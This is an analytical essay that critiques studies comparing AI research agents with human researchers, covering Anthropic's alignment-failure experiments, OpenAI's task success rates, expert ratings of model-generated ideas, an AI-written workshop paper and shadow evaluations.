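The researchers could use AI to search for papers and write up their ideas, but the concept had to be their own. They submitted a description of it, and Chen and colleagues implemented it and trained the resulting model three times with different random seeds. The agents could train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, see the score, change the method and try again.

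The number of attempts alone could explain why the agents had the best method on all seven failures. If their ideas were no better than the researchers' and nobody learned anything from feedback, then with 150 attempts against about four, the agents would still have the best method on any one failure 97% of the time, and on all seven about 82% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the agents' attempts were often variations on each other, but winning all seven is still weak evidence that an agent has better ideas than a researcher.

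The scoring also put anyone who couldn't test an idea at a disadvantage. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvement on them, so a method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks but made no progress on a fourth scored zero. A method that noticeably harmed the model's general abilities also scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero under these two rules. A researcher who could run even one trial might have seen the problem and fixed it.

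On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours, or about 20 attempts at a rate of 150 in 48 hours. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero, they took 8.6 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't iterate, and they note that picking the best of 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. They also say that researchers at leading laboratories might have more time, resources and reason to develop stronger ideas. Their wording became more careful between versions. The first version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, lacks "well-characterized", and its abstract doesn't include the description of the human methods as "one-shot".

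#### The deception chart

Anthropic's summary repeats the caveat about iteration, but its chart for deception makes the agents' lead look much larger than it would against the best human idea. The agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, and the human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of ideas from six researchers.

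The fairer figure, given in the text, is that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on whether the 20% means percentage points and which agent run it refers to. The person who made it had never seen a score, but the proposal came fairly close to the best of about 150 attempts.

#### Human ideas as a starting point

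Chen and colleagues also started 30 new agent runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the agents didn't need a researcher to tell them where to begin. The result doesn't show that the researchers' ideas were poor, because both groups had read the same survey of human research and an agent could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

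The study supports the claim that agents with two days of feedback can beat ideas that researchers never got to test. It does not settle whether agents do this kind of research better than people. Chen and colleagues recorded every agent method in order, so without recruiting new participants they could publish the scores of the agents' first proposals and compare them with the 30 human ideas. The remaining checks would require the score of every human idea, the hours each researcher actually spent, and a new group of researchers who can see their scores and try again.

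The same study also compared the agents, less directly, with Anthropic's staff. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On an automated safety audit, the model trained on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent used about 2,400 examples, and in its summary, Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure. But the early version had already had some safety training, and the agent was working to improve results on that same audit. Anthropic's staff also had to prepare the model for problems outside the ten that the audit covers. To support the efficiency figure, Anthropic would have to say what its production data was for and how much of it served those ten problems.

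### Estimated hours at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents on the work its researchers give them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

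These figures include no human score because nobody gave the same tasks to a group of researchers. We don't know how many a person would have completed in the estimated time, but it would not have been all of them, since many people failed at the timed tasks in *Think Fast*. An agent that completes 46% of its tasks might be well behind a human colleague or fairly close to one.

OpenAI's estimated hours are also a weak substitute for measured times. METR's measured times depended on how it paid people and how well they knew the work, and estimates can be even less accurate. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a model's estimates of human hours were too low. If OpenAI's estimates are also too low, they understate the difficulty of the tasks its agents complete, and if they are too high, they overstate it.

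Anthropic has published a more extreme estimate. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one type of software error, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Nobody timed this work, and Anthropic might never have assigned it to a person.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic rated at over 40 expert hours. It infers that the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, is probably over 40 hours. With only three tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval).

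#### What went into the 46%

OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large, because success rates vary a lot by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. In the following invented example, researchers delegate only monitoring training runs and writing the software that runs finished models, and the agents get no better at either.

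| | Monitoring (79% succeed) | Software for running models (25% succeed) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier month | 10% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 30% |
| Later month | 40% of tasks | 60% of tasks | 47% |

The bias could also go the other way. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could settle this by reporting the success rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

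The Rundown AI reports that the success charts in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 succeed, 35 fail and 35 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 65%.

Some of the tasks counted as successes may also have needed human help. Infobae and TechRadar describe the October tasks as completed autonomously, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention. If OpenAI counted success the same way in October, the share that agents finished without help is well below the headline rates. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human correction.

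In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that succeeds on about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours may well complete some that last days, but it would not do so reliably enough for anyone to skip checking its work.

To check the 46%, an outsider would need to know:

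- who or what estimated the hours, and whether they did so before seeing the agent's result
- how those estimates compare with the times of people who did similar tasks
- what counted as success, including how much human help it allowed
- how many tasks had an uncertain outcome
- how the mix of tasks changed from month to month.

Even with all of this, the result would only be a success rate for agents. Comparing agents with people would also require giving researchers a random sample of the same tasks, with the same instructions, and having someone grade both sets of work without knowing who did it.

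OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the agents with a colleague, and Infobae reports that 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The comparison understates the engineer's value, because in practice the engineer would have the newest model too. A researcher might also prefer a less able assistant because it is always available and can run several jobs at once. Among the same researchers, those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea for GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

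## Open-ended research judged by other researchers

TasteVal and Anthropic's automated alignment research both gave agents a number to improve, but much research has no such number. No program can calculate how good an idea is or whether a paper deserves publication, so researchers rely on the opinions of others in their field. Several studies compare models with people by having experts rate whole ideas or papers. The results depend on who the experts are, what they know about the author and how much they agree with each other.

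### Ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* that experts rated a model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. All the ideas were about better ways to prompt language models, a topic in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text).

Si and colleagues recruited 49 people, mostly PhD students, who had published at least one paper at a major AI venue. Each chose one of seven topics and had ten days to write up a single idea, which took an average of 5.5 hours. Each received $300, and the top five received a $1,000 bonus.

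The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the same instructions and could look up papers. It wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues entered the top-ranked ideas in the comparison, along with a second set that one of them had picked by hand from the model's output.

A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style so that reviewers couldn't identify the author from the writing. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human and AI proposals apart were right half the time, the same as guessing. Finally, 79 researchers, paid $25 per review, wrote 298 reviews and scored the ideas from 1 to 10.

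| Average score | Researchers' ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of model ideas scored higher on novelty than the researchers' ideas, by a statistically significant margin. On overall quality, the ideas that the model ranked itself scored about the same as the researchers' ideas. The hand-picked set scored higher, but this was partly due to the person who picked it.

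The human baseline is a researcher's typical idea, not their best. Of the 49 people, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model could also choose from about 200 ideas per topic, while each person submitted one. That probably helped the model less than it seems, because its ranking method was poor. When Si and colleagues checked the method against the reviewers' scores, it correctly distinguished high-rated ideas from low-rated ones only 53.3% of the time.

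The reviewers didn't agree much with each other either. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers of finished conference papers agree 66% to 72% of the time on this measure. A shared bias might explain why the model came out ahead, though random disagreement can't. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement and novelty but hardly at all with feasibility, so an idea that sounded fresh could score well even if it would be hard to carry out.

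Rating ideas one at a time also does not show how often the model repeated itself. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the range of ideas that models produce with the range found in published papers.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ratings would still hold once the ideas were tried in experiments. They had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the first study. The researchers chose their preferred topics but were given an idea at random, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. Nineteen worked on a human idea and 24 on one from the model.

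The participants had three months and earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper after an average of 103 hours of work, and 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
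|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four measures and ended behind on all four. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The human lead at the end is not significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of one project aren't independent evidence about whether the model or humans have better ideas.

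The people who carried out the model's ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours against 113 for the other group, which may have hurt those ideas, but they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and for sticking to the original idea, so differences in execution are unlikely to explain the result.

Luck may account for some of the fall. The 24 model ideas in the follow-up started with an average overall score of 5.38, above the 4.83 that the model's top-ranked ideas averaged in the full study. Scores that start unusually high tend to drop when new people rate the same thing. But even if all the excess was luck, the model's ideas would still have lost about 1.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the researchers' ideas.

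The 2024 finding still accurately describes how experts reacted to written proposals. It no longer supports the claim that the model had better ideas, or even more novel ones, because its lead on novelty disappeared along with its other leads. It remains unclear whether the model's ideas or the humans' were better. Both studies used a model from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The follow-up by Si and colleagues also raises doubts about how well experts can judge ideas from proposals. An idea's scores before and after it was carried out were mostly only weakly correlated. For the model's ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to score lower on excitement as finished projects. Any comparison based only on proposals therefore mainly measures reviewers' first impressions.

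### A paper that passed peer review

Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that a paper written entirely by the company's system, the AI Scientist-v2, passed peer review at a workshop. The workshop was part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading machine learning conferences, and it invited negative results. The system had tried a change to training that was meant to help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and its paper reported that the change didn't help.

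*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system proposed about 40 ideas, from which the researchers picked three. The system then carried out each of the three several times, and the researchers chose the best manuscript for each idea. Nobody edited the text, code or results. The researchers compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit.

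The comparison is reasonable, because the workshop's human authors presumably held back their weaker work too. But people chose which ideas deserved an experiment and which results were worth reporting, and those choices are part of research. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review, not how often it would.

The workshop received 43 submissions, including the three from the system. One of those three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45%. The other two did not score high enough to be accepted. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same experiment, gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, compared with 32% for the main conference.

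The workshop's usual acceptance rate of 70% is the nearest thing to a human baseline. At that rate, about two of three papers would be accepted on average, and at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. The system had one of its three papers accepted, which is below the usual rate, but one or none of three typical papers would be accepted 22% of the time. Sakana AI has since written that the accepted paper "scored higher than 55% of human-authored papers", which is consistent with its rank but leaves out the two that were not accepted.

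According to the guidelines of the I Can't Believe It's Not Better workshop, the organisers told reviewers beforehand that three of the 43 papers were AI-generated. They didn't say which three, and they offered to reassign papers for anyone who preferred not to review AI work. Yamada and colleagues' report is inconsistent on this point. One passage says reviewers learned of the experiment only after the review, while others say they were warned in advance. Reviewers might have marked down papers they suspected were AI-generated, but letting sceptics opt out might have left the AI-generated papers with friendlier reviewers.

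The paper also did not go through the last stage of review, because the team had agreed to withdraw any accepted paper. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it at that stage, but Lu and colleagues report that the organisers thought acceptance very likely.

The accepted work had a flaw that could seriously affect its results. When the team checked the code, they found that about 57% of the examples overlapped between the training and test sets. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions this. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

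The system produced a paper that passed review at a workshop where most papers pass. The experiment doesn't show that the system matches the researchers who submit there, since its success rate was lower than theirs even after people had picked its best work.

#### An automated reviewer that is easier to please

Lu and colleagues also built a program that reviews papers, and used it to show that the system's papers improve as the underlying models do. They report that this Automated Reviewer performs on par with people. On 2025 conference papers, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as human reviewers achieved in an earlier study. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject.

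The program and human reviewers have the same average error rate but tend to make opposite mistakes. The program accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17%. It rejected 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted, while human reviewers rejected 52%. A weak paper by an agent is therefore about three times as likely to get past the program as past a person. The upward trend could still be real, but the program's approval is poor evidence that human reviewers would accept a paper.

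### Questions from two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that even human peer review is a weak test. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes.

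Their alternative is a "shadow evaluation". An agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resembles its training data. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, a separate GPU budget and web access.

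The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches. But the agents dropped the promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents' papers were full of negative findings, although the authors found a few minor results interesting.

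#### Was the rejection fair?

Several conditions could have lowered the agents' scores. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own view of how to answer the question, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon achieve runaway self-improvement, which they disclose.

It probably didn't change the verdict. The AI reviewer that checked the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, though one outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts. Both papers also ran past the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS could have rejected them unread for that alone. People even helped the agents by extending the five-day deadline by a day and asking for a clearer rewrite.

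One agent used just over a third of its $3,000 model credit and the other about 40%, so neither result shows what the full budget would produce. But the agents could check their balance at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use it. Stopping early was their own mistake, though a better scaffold might have prevented it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with only a few hundred dollars of that left for writing. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses, which makes the unspent budget a less likely explanation for the failures, but this was only one more run.

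The study also has only two cases, and with no successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0% to 84%. Before the runs, twelve of the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak accept or better. An agent with that chance on each paper would fail on both about half the time.

The study's largest gap is its lack of a human baseline. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days to work on it. That researcher's paper might well have been rejected too. Even the original authors' papers had a low chance of acceptance, since Yamada and colleagues put the acceptance rate at leading conferences at 20–30%. A fairer test would give researchers new to the question the same budget and deadline as the agents, and have outside experts grade both sets of papers without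 knowing who wrote them.

There is good evidence that these agents didn't write a publishable paper on either question, but not enough to tell whether a researcher would have done better in the same time. The title of the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is much broader than these findings, though the essay calls them tentative. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and stronger models. They couldn't use Claude Fable 5 this time because Anthropic had limited what the model could do in frontier AI research.

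Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, give a more favourable account of recent agents, also without a human baseline. They told groups of agents to make progress in areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and supplied no ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could check. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had reviewed, but they expect a full review to take months and don't claim that all of the work is correct or new. A computer can verify some of it step by step, but can't verify in this way whether a machine learning experiment was worth running. Gusev and Bernal Neira also warn that a limit found in one model applies only to that model on that date, which is a fair caution about the shadow evaluations.

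### When researchers' opinions are the answer key

Much of the trouble in the shadow evaluations came from poor judgement about which ideas to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill directly by asking models to choose between proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored several proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a preference between two proposals only if a researcher scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion. This left 92 pairs of proposals.

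Fable 5, the best model, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error is about ten points, so even this result is hard to distinguish from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that people would score 77%, based on how often scores from the researchers in the other discussion pair favoured the same proposal. On the 50 pairs of proposals where one of those researchers had scored both, agreement was 83%.

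Nobody knows which proposal would have led to better research, so the correct answer is whichever one a confident researcher preferred, and the human score is how often other researchers shared that preference. If a model rejected the preferred proposal because of a real flaw that all the researchers had missed, its answer would be marked wrong.

Disagreement among researchers also limits the score a perfect judge could get. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better proposal 87% of the time. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of the time. A perfect judge would score only 87%, because 13% of the answers in the key would be wrong. A model could beat the human score of 77% in this example by judging better than a typical researcher. But if researchers shared a mistaken preference, a model could also beat the human score by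 copying that preference.

Baig and colleagues chose the pairs in a way that raised the human score. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions. Discussion and the requirement of strong confidence raised this to 68%, and the two-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore describes people when they were most certain and had talked to a colleague, while the model answered alone. This method couldn't show that a model was worse than researchers on the ordinary choices where they hardly agree.

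Fable 5 also did worse when both proposals addressed the same research question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question.

The gap between 60% and 77% is fairly good evidence that Fable 5 doesn't share experienced researchers' preferences in clear cases. We don't know whether it is worse than they are at picking research that will succeed, and experts' ratings in the idea study also predicted success poorly. Carrying out both proposals in each pair would show which one works better, without relying on first impressions. At the rates Si and colleagues paid for an average project, this would cost about $5,300 a pair, not counting computing and reviews.
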